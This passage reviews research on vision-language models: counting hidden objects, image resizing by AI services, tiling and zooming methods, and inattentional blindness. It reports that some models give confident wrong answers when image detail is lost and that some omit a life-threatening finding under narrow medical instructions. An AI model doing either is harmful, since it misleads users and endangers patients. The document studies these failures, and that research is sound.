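*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice. When asked how many objects were physically there, GPT-6 Astra was off by 2.7 on average and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model overall, by 2.0, while five people were off by 0.02. GPT-6 Astra was off by 3.0 even when it only had to count every appearance in the picture, reflections included. The correct count for that task averages about 11. Neither task requires inferring objects that are out of sight, so the results don't show whether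 newer models are better at completing a pattern.

*TriViewBench* (2026), which shows models the same scene from several sides, also found that models undercounted when they had to count only visible objects. It attributes this to poor perception of detail, in line with the CAPTURe results.

### Reconstructing features behind the cover

CAPTURe's images all have a regular pattern, which few cluttered scenes do. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visible Evidence*, introduce CountOCC, an extension of CountGD that drops this assumption. It works as follows:

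1. The user names the kind of object to count and can mark an example in the image.
2. Grounding DINO looks for things that might be in the way, using prompts such as "object in front", and SAM 2 outlines them. This takes about 0.6 seconds per image.
3. An image network computes features on three grids, from fine to coarse. CountOCC discards the features inside the outlined area and puts blank placeholders there.
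4. Each placeholder draws information from the other placeholders, from the visible features and from the name and examples. It becomes an estimate of the features that the network would have computed with nothing in the way.
5. CountGD's last stage counts the objects in the completed grids.

CountOCC was trained on FSC-147 photographs with black rectangles placed over them. A second network received the uncovered photographs, and CountOCC learned to match that network's features and to base its count on the same parts of the image. CountOCC never draws the hidden objects. In a test on covered photographs of car parks, filling in the covered area with an image generator before running CountGD was no better than running CountGD alone.

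The table gives the average miscount in objects per image (for the street scenes, per kind of object in each image). The middle column allows a fair comparison because it shows a version of CountGD trained on the same covered photographs but without feature reconstruction.

| Test images | CountGD | CountGD, trained on covered photographs | CountOCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered FSC-147 photographs | 14.4 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
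| Covered car parks from above | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CAPTURe photographs | 15.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Street scenes (KINS) | 31.8 | 14.3 | 10.7 |

Training on covered photographs alone produced more than 80% of the improvement on CAPTURe and the street scenes, about two thirds on the car parks and a third on FSC-147. Reconstruction added the rest. On the FSC-147 test photographs, CountOCC's error on the hidden objects was 5.8, against 18.2 for the original CountGD. On uncovered photographs, its error was somewhat higher than CountGD's, at 7.0 against 5.7.

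The CAPTURe figures need some caution. Arib and colleagues present them as a test on a new dataset, but CountOCC had probably learned from many of the same scenes. It trained on FSC-147's training photographs, and most CAPTURe photographs come from parts of FSC-147 outside its test set. CountGD's error also differs widely between the two papers, at 10.3% on the 149 photographs and 37.7% on the 822 that Arib and colleagues used.

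The street scenes are the most realistic test, because objects in them hide one another naturally. CountOCC miscounted pedestrians by 16 on average, compared with 76 for CountGD. Few street photographs contain 76 people, so CountGD must have been counting many who weren't there, and most of the improvement probably has little to do with hidden pedestrians. An average error of 16 is still far too large for use in a car.

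### When the picture doesn't settle the number

Arib and colleagues show four examples of CountOCC estimating how many objects are completely hidden in an image. Its estimate was correct for a stack of toilet paper, where the regular spacing of the visible rolls suggests how the stack continues, and for an irregular picture of food, which has no such cue. It estimated three hidden gulls where there were four, and five hidden stamps where there were four. Arib and colleagues describe the results as estimates based on the visible surroundings and learned regularities, since no program can recover what the image doesn't contain.

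People lose their advantage when most of the objects are hidden in a pile. In *Counting Stacked Objects* (Dumery, Etté and colleagues, 2024), 33 participants made 1,485 guesses about 45 real piles and containers of 19 to 20,063 items. The average participant's errors added up to 79% of the true total, compared with 60% when the researchers pooled everyone's guesses. Most participants said they had counted along each side and multiplied, and those who took longer did no better.

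Dumery and colleagues instead estimate the pile's volume from many photographs, and use how deep one can see between the objects to estimate the share of that volume they fill. The number of objects is then N = γV/v, where V is the pile's volume, γ is the filled share and v is the volume of one object. If 20-millilitre objects fill 60% of a 10-litre pile, it contains 0.6 × 10,000 ÷ 20 = 300 objects. Their program miscounted by 36%. The method works because large piles of identical objects have a fairly even density, so the hidden part resembles the visible part.

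A cluttered table has no such regularity. If two mugs are in view and a large plant hides part of the table, the correct count is "at least two". *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a statement as true if it holds in every complete scene that fits the images, false if it holds in none, and undetermined otherwise. The lowest possible count is the number of different objects of that kind in view. This is also the exact count if the hidden space has no room for another one. For example, a narrow hidden strip might have room for another pen but not another laptop, so only the laptop count would be exact.

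One study demonstrates how ambiguous a single view can be with 4,800 groups of computer-generated scenes. The three scenes in each group look identical from one camera but contain different hidden objects, for example no bottle, one bottle or two. A vision-language model trained on these groups, with added components that track what each view has ruled out, answered 64% of 5,000 questions exactly right. The same model trained only on questions and answers scored 39%. On rooms not in the training data, the improved model scored 50%.

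By this rule, CAPTURe's answers would be wrong if the instructions didn't say that the pattern continues. If 12 cups of a 4 × 4 grid are visible, the photograph shows only that there are at least 12, because someone may have taken the other four. CAPTURe therefore tests whether a model can follow a stated assumption to its conclusion, but not whether it can tell when the assumption is justified.

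Nothing on a road determines how many people are behind a parked van, and a car usually doesn't need the number. It needs to allow for someone being there, and the rule covers that. But a person could be behind almost any van, and a car that slowed to walking pace for each one would hardly move on a street full of parked vehicles. So it also needs an estimate of how likely someone is to be there, which neither CAPTURe nor the tabletop scenes test.

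## Small details in large photographs

A camera records a small object in the open, unlike a person hidden behind a parked van, but most of the object's pixels can disappear before a VLM receives the picture. In an example from Vohra and Xu, a drone photographs a car park in an image 8,000 pixels wide and 6,000 high, one car is 20 pixels wide, and a user asks a VLM for the car's colour. Claude receives the photograph with the car reduced to about 6 pixels wide. OpenAI's service rejects the photograph at the default setting.

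### What each service does to the photograph

Every service limits how many visual tokens one image can use. For recent Claude models, Anthropic allows at most 2,576 pixels on either side and 4,784 tokens per image, with each token covering 28 by 28 pixels. The service shrinks a photograph that exceeds either limit to the largest size that meets both. At 2,576 by 1,932 pixels, the drone photograph would meet the first limit but need 92 × 69 = 6,348 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 2,212 by 1,659, which needs 79 × 60 = 4,740. The street photograph with the five bicycles has a quarter as many pixels as the drone photograph, but Claude receives both at 2,212 by 1,659.

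Gemini turns every image into a nearly fixed number of tokens. The user can choose a maximum of 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240, and the default is 1,120. At the default, a 4:3 photograph becomes 38 by 28 tokens, whatever its size.

OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its guide puts the limit at 30,000 per image. The service rejects larger images instead of resizing them automatically. The drone photograph needs 250 × 188 = 47,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks it to at most 2,500, but OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* recommends this only when the task doesn't need the original resolution or exact coordinates.

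Applied to the drone photograph, these rules give:

| Service and setting | What the model receives | Width of the car | Width of the car in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, recent models | 2,212 × 1,659 pixels | 5.5 pixels | 0.20 |
| Gemini, default | 1,064 tokens | about 6 pixels | 0.10 |
| OpenAI, default | an error message | – | – |
| OpenAI, high | 1,824 × 1,368 pixels | 4.6 pixels | 0.14 |
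| Qwen3.8-27B, an open model | 4,704 × 3,520 pixels | 12 pixels | 0.37 |

The pixel width for Gemini is an estimate, since Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers. In tests by Vohra and Xu, Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if the service shrank large images to about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side, so each of its tokens carries more detail than one of Claude's. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare detail between services, though a fair one within a single service.

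### An eye exam for models

To measure how much detail survives, Vohra and Xu gave seven models a test like an optician's chart. Each image showed a random code of five letters and digits on a plain grey background, with a thick red ring around it so that the model didn't have to search for it. The capital letters were between 4 and 128 pixels tall, and the background came in four sizes. The readable size is the letter height at which a model gets half of the codes exactly right.

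| Readable letter height in pixels, by width of the image | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, same tokens as the default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

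The models could read letters as small as 4 to 6 pixels tall in small images, but most needed letters about three times as tall in the largest ones. For an 8K photograph (7,680 by 4,320 pixels), the fitted curves predict a minimum readable height of 10 to 13 pixels at the default settings of the services that accept it.

Claude's older models used a lower limit of 1,568 tokens, so comparing the two limits directly tests whether shrinking causes this. On the two largest images, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side. If shrinking explains everything, the readable size should be 1.74 times as large under the old limit. At a width of 8,000 pixels, the ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. At 4,096 it was only about 1.55 for both, so the fit is good but not perfect.

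Qwen doesn't fit the explanation. Its service leaves the three smaller images at full size, yet the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The letters kept all their pixels but had far more grey background around them, so something other than the size of the object also matters.

### Too few tokens, or too much to do

Shi and colleagues describe both problems with two quantities. The first, S, is the number of tokens an object spans per side:

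S = ms/t

Here m is the object's size in pixels in the original image, s is the factor by which the service or the user resizes the image, and t is the width of a token in pixels. For the car in an image sent to Claude, m is 20, s is 2,212 ÷ 8,000 = 0.277 and t is 28, so S is about 0.2. A user can calculate S without calling the model.

The second quantity, L, is how much the model must search and report in one call. It covers the objects to list, the look-alikes to rule out and everything else in the picture. Shi and colleagues have no single formula for L and use the number of objects as a rough measure.

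In the experiments, a model must find every copy of a symbol and return the position of each. Recall rises gradually with S. The value of S at which a model finds half the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 across the eight models compared on this measure. In one test, raising only Gemini 3.8's token budget while keeping the pixels fixed increased recall of 8-pixel symbols from 0.44 to 0.54 and then to 0.71.

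To isolate L, the researchers kept S constant and added content. Qwen3-VL found both symbols when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. GPT-5.6's recall on large architectural drawings fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when the researchers packed eight tiles into one image instead of sending them separately, although half of the packed images held four targets or fewer. So a call can overload a model even when the answer is short. The models stopped listing early, placed points less precisely or reported similar-looking symbols, even though they had room to write more.

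### The price of seeing the whole photograph

Giving the car a comfortable S of 1.5, wherever it is parked, would take at least 270,000 tokens, 57 times as many as Claude receives in one image. The photograph contains 8,000 × 6,000 ÷ 20² = 120,000 squares the size of the car, and each needs 1.5² = 2.25 tokens.

The number of tokens rises with the square of S, so doubling S takes four times as many tokens. If Anthropic doubled Claude's token limit, the largest S available in one call would therefore rise by only 41%.

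At its original size, the car would span 20 ÷ 28 = 0.7 tokens. Reaching 1.5 tokens would require enlarging the photograph 2.1 times, which adds no detail. Enlarging helps only some models. When Shi and colleagues doubled the size of images with 8-pixel symbols, GPT-5.6 found 83% of the symbols instead of 65%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no better.

### Splitting without losing anything

The obvious remedy for both problems is to cut the photograph into views and send each one to the model separately. Shi and colleagues worked out that the model will find, on average, at least as many objects this way as it would in the whole image if no view shows the objects smaller than the whole image does and neighbouring views overlap by the width of one object.

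The proof also assumes that, on average, giving the model more tokens per object does not hurt its performance, and neither does giving it less content in a call. Individual images may be exceptions.

Because the views overlap by a car's width, every car appears whole in at least one of them. That view is the original photograph with everything outside it cropped away, and perhaps enlarged. By assumption, neither change lowers the average chance of finding the car, so across all the cars, the model should find at least as many on average in the views as in the whole photograph. Without the overlap, the argument fails because a car that lies across a cut may not be whole in any view, and a model could satisfy both assumptions and still miss it every time. In the researchers' images, a plain two-by-two split left 9% to 19% of the objects on a cut.

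Their rule for splitting follows from this:

1. Calculate S for the whole image.
2. Aim for that value or 1.5, whichever is larger. The figure of 1.5 lies above the half-recall point of every model they tested.
3. Resize the image to reach it, and cut it into the largest views the service accepts at full size, overlapping by one object.
4. Send each view separately and map the answers back to the original image.

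With Claude, a square view of 69 by 69 tokens covers 920 by 920 pixels of the original drone photograph. Covering the whole photograph takes nine columns and seven rows, or 63 views and about 300,000 tokens. The theoretical minimum is 270,000 tokens without overlaps and about 280,000 with them, so the rule comes close to it here. The rule does worse on images only one or two views wide.

The researchers sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, using 3,398 images. In the strictest test, 24 of the 40 comparisons differed significantly in the direction the assumptions predict, and none differed significantly in the opposite direction. Among 89 further comparisons, 60 agreed significantly and four disagreed. Where S had been below 1.5, splits that never made objects appear smaller raised recall by 0.10 to 0.46 on average.

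They then tried the rule itself on 34 architectural drawings and 60 composite floor plans:

| | Recall on drawings, whole → split | Tokens, drawings | Recall on floor plans, whole → split | Tokens, floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | × 8.6 | 0.63 → 0.61 | × 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 → 0.92 | × 5.2 | 0.51 → 0.56 | × 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.85 → 0.98 | × 7.5 | 0.50 → 0.57 | × 6.7 |
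| Gemini 3.8 | 0.62 → 0.90 | × 7.6 | 0.25 → 0.43 | × 6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.37 → 0.56 | × 6.1 | 0.05 → 0.12 | × 3.5 |

Five of the ten gains in recall are statistically significant: both for Gemini 3.8, both for Qwen3-VL, and Gemini 4's on drawings. GPT-6.1 had little room to improve on the drawings and used 8.6 times as many tokens. On the floor plans, 49 of its 60 images fitted into a single view, so the rule rarely split them.

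The safety guarantee covers only recall. Precision could fall, because more views give a model more chances to report something that isn't there, and an object in an overlap may appear twice in the results. However, precision rose significantly in six of the ten settings. The guarantee is also relative to the model's recall on the whole image, so a model that finds 5% of the symbols there may still find only 12% after a safe split.

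### When more pixels make things worse

Some common ways of splitting break the first condition without the user noticing. One recipe that Shi and colleagues tested resizes every image until the target symbol is 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into 1,024-pixel tiles. On a drawing 11,236 pixels wide, this raised S from 0.40 to about 1.4. On a small drawing whose symbols were already 142 pixels across, it lowered S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. Recall fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset combinations where the recipe shrank objects.

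The four comparisons that contradicted the assumptions are harder to explain. All involved OpenAI models that received unusually large images. When GPT-5.6, with reasoning switched on, received 14 large drawings at their original resolution instead of at 1,600 pixels wide, its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.33. It often reported about the right number of symbols but in the wrong places, and shifting or rescaling its answers did not correct them. Gemini 3.8's highest resolution setting made no noticeable difference on the same kind of drawing.

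These results concern GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The newer models may share the weakness, because GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also misread some large text in the eye exam at the setting that keeps images at full size. Shrinking the drone photograph to 6,400 by 4,800 pixels, exactly 30,000 patches, would avoid the rejection and leave the car 16 pixels wide, with an S of 0.5, but the model might use those pixels badly. Sending a few test images both ways is an easy precaution.

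### Tiles and zooms on real photographs

Symbols in drawings are a narrow test. Vohra and Xu also collected 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, including everyday scenes, satellite images and security footage. Each question included an option to say that the image didn't show enough detail, but choosing it counted as wrong.

They compared three main ways of sending a photograph. The first sent it unchanged. The second sent a shrunken overview with tiles cut from the original, nine for photographs at least 4,000 pixels on the long side and four for smaller ones. The third was a two-step zoom. The model first gave the edges of the region it needed, then received that region, cut from the original with a margin, alongside the overview.

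| Correct answers (%) | Unchanged | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Splitting the photographs into tiles raised the scores of Claude and Gemini by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. OpenAI's models gained much more, mainly because tiles avoided rejections. OpenAI's service had rejected 215 of the 601 photographs, and on the 386 it accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% without any help. Paying for Gemini's highest resolution setting added only 3.7 to 5.5 points.

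The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling. It matched or beat tiling on Gemini and trailed it by 2.5 points on Sonnet. Gemini Flash-Lite failed to return a usable region in 13% of cases and Flash in 4%, and the second call then sent the whole photograph again.

Undoing the service's shrinking explains only part of the gain. On the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. S stays the same for these photographs, because the tiles show the object at the same size. The gain fits with L, since each tile holds less to search. Vohra and Xu believe tiles also help because a small object fills more of each image, but they did not test this.

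Nine tiles and an overview of the drone photograph also take Claude far fewer tokens than the 1.5 rule, about 47,000 instead of 300,000. In a tile, the car would be roughly 15 pixels wide, an S of about 0.55. Most questions apparently don't need an S of 1.5, but even the best result in the table has about one question in six wrong, and some of those may need a higher S than nine tiles provide.

### What a model answers when the detail is gone

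A user who doesn't split a photograph into tiles needs some warning when detail has been lost. To study this, Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong with the unchanged photograph. The detail was in the file, so in most of these cases processing the photograph whole probably lost it. Chance explains a few, since the model also got some questions wrong with tiles and right with the unchanged photograph.

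| Wrong answers when the detail was probably lost (%) | Not enough detail to tell | A wrong guess, confidence below 70 | A wrong guess, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57 | 0 | 43 |

Claude and Gemini chose the "not enough detail" option about equally often. When they guessed, Claude usually reported low confidence and Gemini never did. In nearly half of these cases, a Gemini user therefore gets a confident wrong answer that can't be distinguished from a correct one by the reply alone.

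The models did better in the eye exam, where they seldom reported having read codes that were far too small for them. A code can't be plausibly guessed, whereas a question such as "What colour is the car?" can, and its four options provide possible answers. The same tendency to give a likely answer made models report a ball on an empty baseball field.

Claude's unsure replies can show when a photograph needs tiling or zooming. Sending the photograph unchanged, and tiling it only after an unsure reply, scored 72.4% with Haiku and 82.9% with Sonnet. Both scores are within 1.4 points of tiling every photograph, and the method used 62% to 70% of the tokens. Using the two-step zoom instead of tiling after an unsure reply reduced this to 36% to 39% of the tokens, and the loss stayed within 3 points. Gemini missed too many details without giving an unsure reply, so zooming every time is better for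 that model.

Predicting the problem before calling the model worked less well. Vohra and Xu tried a rule that zoomed only if the eye exam implied that a detail 16 pixels tall would become unreadable. For Claude and Gemini, the rule left at least 96% of the photographs unchanged and improved results by almost nothing. The exam only requires a model to read a printed letter half the time, which is easier than answering a question about an object in a busy scene. On V*Bench, one of the three benchmarks that supplied the questions, the median target is 36 pixels across its shorter side, and tiles still raised scores by 8 to 18 points.

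### Looking again where the model points

The two-step zoom relies on a model locating the right region of an image even when it can't identify what is there. *SEE* (Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In 20 of the 41 V*Bench questions the model got wrong, the box it suggested overlapped the target well.

Their method first has the model answer the question, and stops if the model's probability for that answer is at least 0.9. Otherwise the model suggests three regions, answers the question again for an enlarged crop of each, and answers once more using its own transcript of any text in the image. The method then adds up the probabilities for each distinct answer and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose the model answers "red" at 0.6 from the whole photograph, "blue" at 0.8 and 0.7 from two crops, "red" at 0.5 from the third crop, and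 "red" at 0.3 with the transcript. The method picks "blue", with a total of 1.5 against 1.4 for "red".

Accuracy on three small-object benchmarks rose from 72.4% to 78.2% on average over five models, with gains of 2.3 to 13.1 points on each. The method decides by vote, which also helps keep correct answers from being changed to wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-4B, it corrected 36.7% of the errors and made 2.4% of the correct answers wrong. HiDe, a rival method that relies on one final pass, corrected 53.3% of the errors but made 18.9% of the correct answers wrong.

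The method depends on the model choosing the right regions. When Popa and colleagues replaced those regions with random crops of the same sizes, accuracy fell below that of a direct answer. A fixed two-by-two grid gained only 1.5 points with this model, compared with 6.7 for the method. These results also support Tsotsos's idea that a second pass helps when it concentrates on the right place. But the method took 5.9 times as long as a direct answer.

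In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) cropped the regions the model had attended to least and asked about each doubtful claim there. Hallucinations fell by 9.8 percentage points, but only on one older model.

A separate program can also choose the crop. In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a network with 256 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to draw one box per question, without needing anyone to mark the correct regions. During training, the network proposed six boxes for each question, and a small VLM received the photograph together with each crop. The reward for each box was the probability that this VLM gave to the correct answer, and training made boxes like those with above-average rewards more likely. Choosing a box took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds and at most 1.7 gigabytes of graphics memory.

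The network also improved the scores of models it had not trained with, including GPT-4.1 nano, whose internals are secret. On V*Bench, GPT-4.1 nano went from 33% to 42%, and Qwen 2.5 VL from 51% to 60%. Without the crop, GPT-4.1 nano declined to answer 31 of the 191 questions, often replying that the object wasn't in the picture. With the best crops, it declined to answer two.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. V*Bench dates from 2024, when many VLMs took images only a few hundred pixels wide, and the models paired with CropVLM received 336 to 512 pixels per side. Qwen3.5-4B, which accepts images of up to 16.8 million pixels, correctly answers 78.5% of the same questions without help and about 90% with the method of Popa and colleagues. Part of that progress is better recognition, but much of it may come from higher input resolution, which keeps small objects visible.

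### Will better models make splitting unnecessary?

Shi and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem of small details in large images, because each call has a fixed token limit and an image can be any size. The largest S that one call can give an object is m√(N/(WH)), where N is the token limit and W and H are the image's width and height. This value falls as the image grows, so for any model, some images are too large.

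That is correct for arbitrarily large images, but most photographs are not arbitrarily large. The S that a model needs is also falling fast. To reach 90% recall and precision on clean test images, Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76, while Gemini 4 needs 0.29 with the same number of tokens. A single call reaches the required S for 19 of the 34 drawings with Gemini 3.8 and for 32 with Gemini 4.

The drone photograph is a harder test. Gemini 4 needs 0.29, so the photograph takes at least 120,000 × 0.29² = about 10,000 tokens, or ten images, compared with 64 images for Gemini 3.8. GPT-6.1 needs 0.57, or 39,000 patches, which is not far above OpenAI's limit of 30,000. A modest increase in that limit would let one call cover the whole car park. Claude Opus 5.5 needs 0.63, or about 48,000 tokens, ten times its present limit. Some companies' models could therefore handle this photograph without splitting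 it within a generation or two.

That optimism has two problems. First, the values come from neat symbols on a white background, and real images are harder. Gemini 4 found 13 percentage points more of the symbols when the researchers split the drawings, although the clean-image figure implied that 32 of the 34 drawings didn't need splitting. The second problem is L, because a call with 39,000 patches contains a whole car park to search, and OpenAI's models have already done worse with very large inputs. Newer models do handle more per call. GPT-6.1 found all 324 symbols in a test where GPT-5.6 found 29%, but that test also used clean images.

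An agent, here a VLM with a zoom tool, can also choose its own crops, so the user does not have to split the image. GPT-5.6 zoomed 11.4 times per drawing on average and sometimes began with a regular grid of crops covering the sheet. On the large sheets it scored an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for tiles the researchers had cut, but used about 75% more input tokens per drawing.

### What zooming cannot fix

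Cropping can restore only the detail that the service removed when it shrank the image. The box 83 metres ahead on the motorway was 6 pixels wide in the car's original camera image, so enlarging it produces a bigger blur. Drawing lines, grids or labels on a shrunken image doesn't add information about the objects either.

Zooming can also remove information needed to answer a question. If a user asks whether the letter box is to the left or right of the man with the cane, the question can't be answered from a crop that shows only the letter box. Popa and colleagues found larger gains on questions about single objects than on questions about relations in nine of ten comparisons. On documents full of text, crops split up the page, and zooming alone lowered the score. In one failure, confident answers from two crops of the wrong logo outvoted a correct first answer.

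Models may see a detail in a crop and still misreport where it is, because an agent that finds a symbol in an enlarged region has to convert its position back to the full image. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the Gemini 3.8 agent got the exact count on 68% of the drawings, but only 64% of its points fell close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% when the researchers cut the tiles and did the conversion themselves. Only 21% of the Qwen3-VL agent's points were close enough. The Gemini agent also used about 376,000 input tokens per drawing, nearly four times as many as tiling used.

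Small error rates also add up when the answer has to be complete. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting all 100 items in a list right. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that people review any count used to make a decision, such as the quantities in a building contractor's bid. A list of the items' positions makes that review possible.

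All of these methods also need the target to be specified. Calculating S requires the object's size. The agents and the splitting rule work from a reference image of the target, and the two-step zoom and the trained cropping network choose regions based on the question. If the question is about the car's colour, nothing directs them to crop the person lying beside it.

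## Seeing only what was asked for

Suppose the person lying beside the car is large and sharp in the photograph, and the user asks only for the car's colour. A VLM may answer "red" and leave out the person, whom the question didn't cover. Shrinking the image would not explain the omission, and neither would an odd setting, since people are common in car parks. People make a similar error, which psychologists have studied for decades.

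### Gorillas on a court and in a lung

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, gave the best-known demonstration. They filmed two teams of three players, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs, and told each viewer to count one team's passes. Partway through the 75-second film, a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. In other versions, a woman carrying an open umbrella walked through instead. The viewers then answered four questions. The first was whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the last was whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

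Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the unexpected figure. Viewers were more likely to miss it when their task was harder. Among those who only counted passes, 64% noticed the figure, compared with 45% of those who kept separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes. Colour also mattered. Among viewers following the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The famous version, in which the gorilla stops and thumps its chest, was an extra test with only 12 viewers, half of whom missed the gorilla.

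*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Drew, Võ and Wolfe repeated the experiment in 2013 with 24 experienced radiologists. Each searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five frames. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Nodules are bright and the gorilla was dark, so the radiologists, like the viewers who followed the white team, were looking for something brighter than the gorilla.

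Inattentional blindness can also make radiologists miss real disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five radiology studies of the effect, some of which used clinically important findings such as a large breast mass. A general warning doesn't seem to help much. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a follow-up experiment in which viewers expected the gorilla but missed other unexpected events.

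### Counting ribs

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a counterpart in AI models. The inattentional gap is the difference between what a model reports when it gets an open question and what it reports when it gets a narrow task. For each image, let R be 1 if the answer mentions the hazard and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

gap = R(open) − R(task)

The average includes only images where R(open) is 1. Say a model mentions an object in 8 of 10 images when the question is open, and in 3 of those 8 when its task is to count something else. The gap is 5/8, or 0.63. The other two images are excluded because the model may be unable to detect the object there. This exclusion matters in medicine, where some models fail even on direct questions. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the general-purpose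 model Qwen answered "yes" for none of 432 images showing an effusion, a build-up of fluid, while the medical model MedGemma detected it in 79%.

For the image test, Shin took 12 public chest images and added either a faint disc or a yellow star over the left or right lung, making 48 test images. Four models received each image twice, once with an instruction to count the pairs of ribs carefully and once with an instruction to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". A later check found that the 12 images included two duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment, so Shin recalculated the results for the eight distinct X-rays that remained.

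| Answers that mentioned the object (%), counting / open | Star, all images | Star, eight X-rays | Disc, eight X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 96 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 / 79 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 / 88 | 56 / 94 | 81 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 / 79 | 50 / 88 | 50 / 81 |

The flawed images made little difference. By Shin's definition, the gap for the star is 100% for both OpenAI models. It is 38% for Sonnet, which left out the star in 8 of the 21 images where it had mentioned it openly, and 37% for Haiku, which left it out in 7 of 19. The Claude models' disc results on the eight X-rays are weaker evidence, because they rest on three images for Sonnet and five for Haiku and could be due to chance.

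The open instruction also gave a hint by asking for anything artificial. On 11 images with nothing added, GPT-4o still reported an artificial object in four and Sonnet in two. Some of GPT-4o's successes with the open question may be lucky guesses, although its false-alarm rate of 36% is too low to explain a hit rate of 96%.

### Findings written out in words

In Shin's larger test, the models read 64 written descriptions of scans instead of images. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and presses on the heart. The three instructions were to report all clinically significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and to report only the nodule, with no mention of anything else.

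| Text-only answers that mentioned the life-threatening finding (%) | All findings | Nodule work-up | Nodule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100 | 53 | 0 |

The middle column is the most relevant, because a doctor could easily ask for a nodule work-up without meaning to exclude anything else. Its lowest figures are probably too low, because the grading programs read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and so missed warnings near the end of long ones. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the whole answers graded, the OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. They also completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten, so they would have scored highly on a benchmark that tested only the work-up.

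Three larger models were given 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5's answers never mentioned the finding under either narrow instruction, but the model often used up its output limit on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mentioned the finding in 0% to 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8's in 83% to 96%. Opus 4.8's answers still mentioned it 96% of the time when the instruction forbade mentioning any other finding or safety warning.

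Short answers are part of the explanation. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the critical finding, whereas answers to the open question averaged 1,770 characters. With three questions about the nodule, answers grew longer and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out. The hazard itself also matters. In written driving scenes with dangers such as a child entering the road, models that were asked only about the vehicle ahead still mentioned the danger 58% to 97% of the time.

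### A second reader

Shin also tested a remedy on the written scan descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the original description and GPT-4o mini's nodule report, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had left out. The two models together reported all 24 findings, while GPT-4o mini alone had mentioned none.

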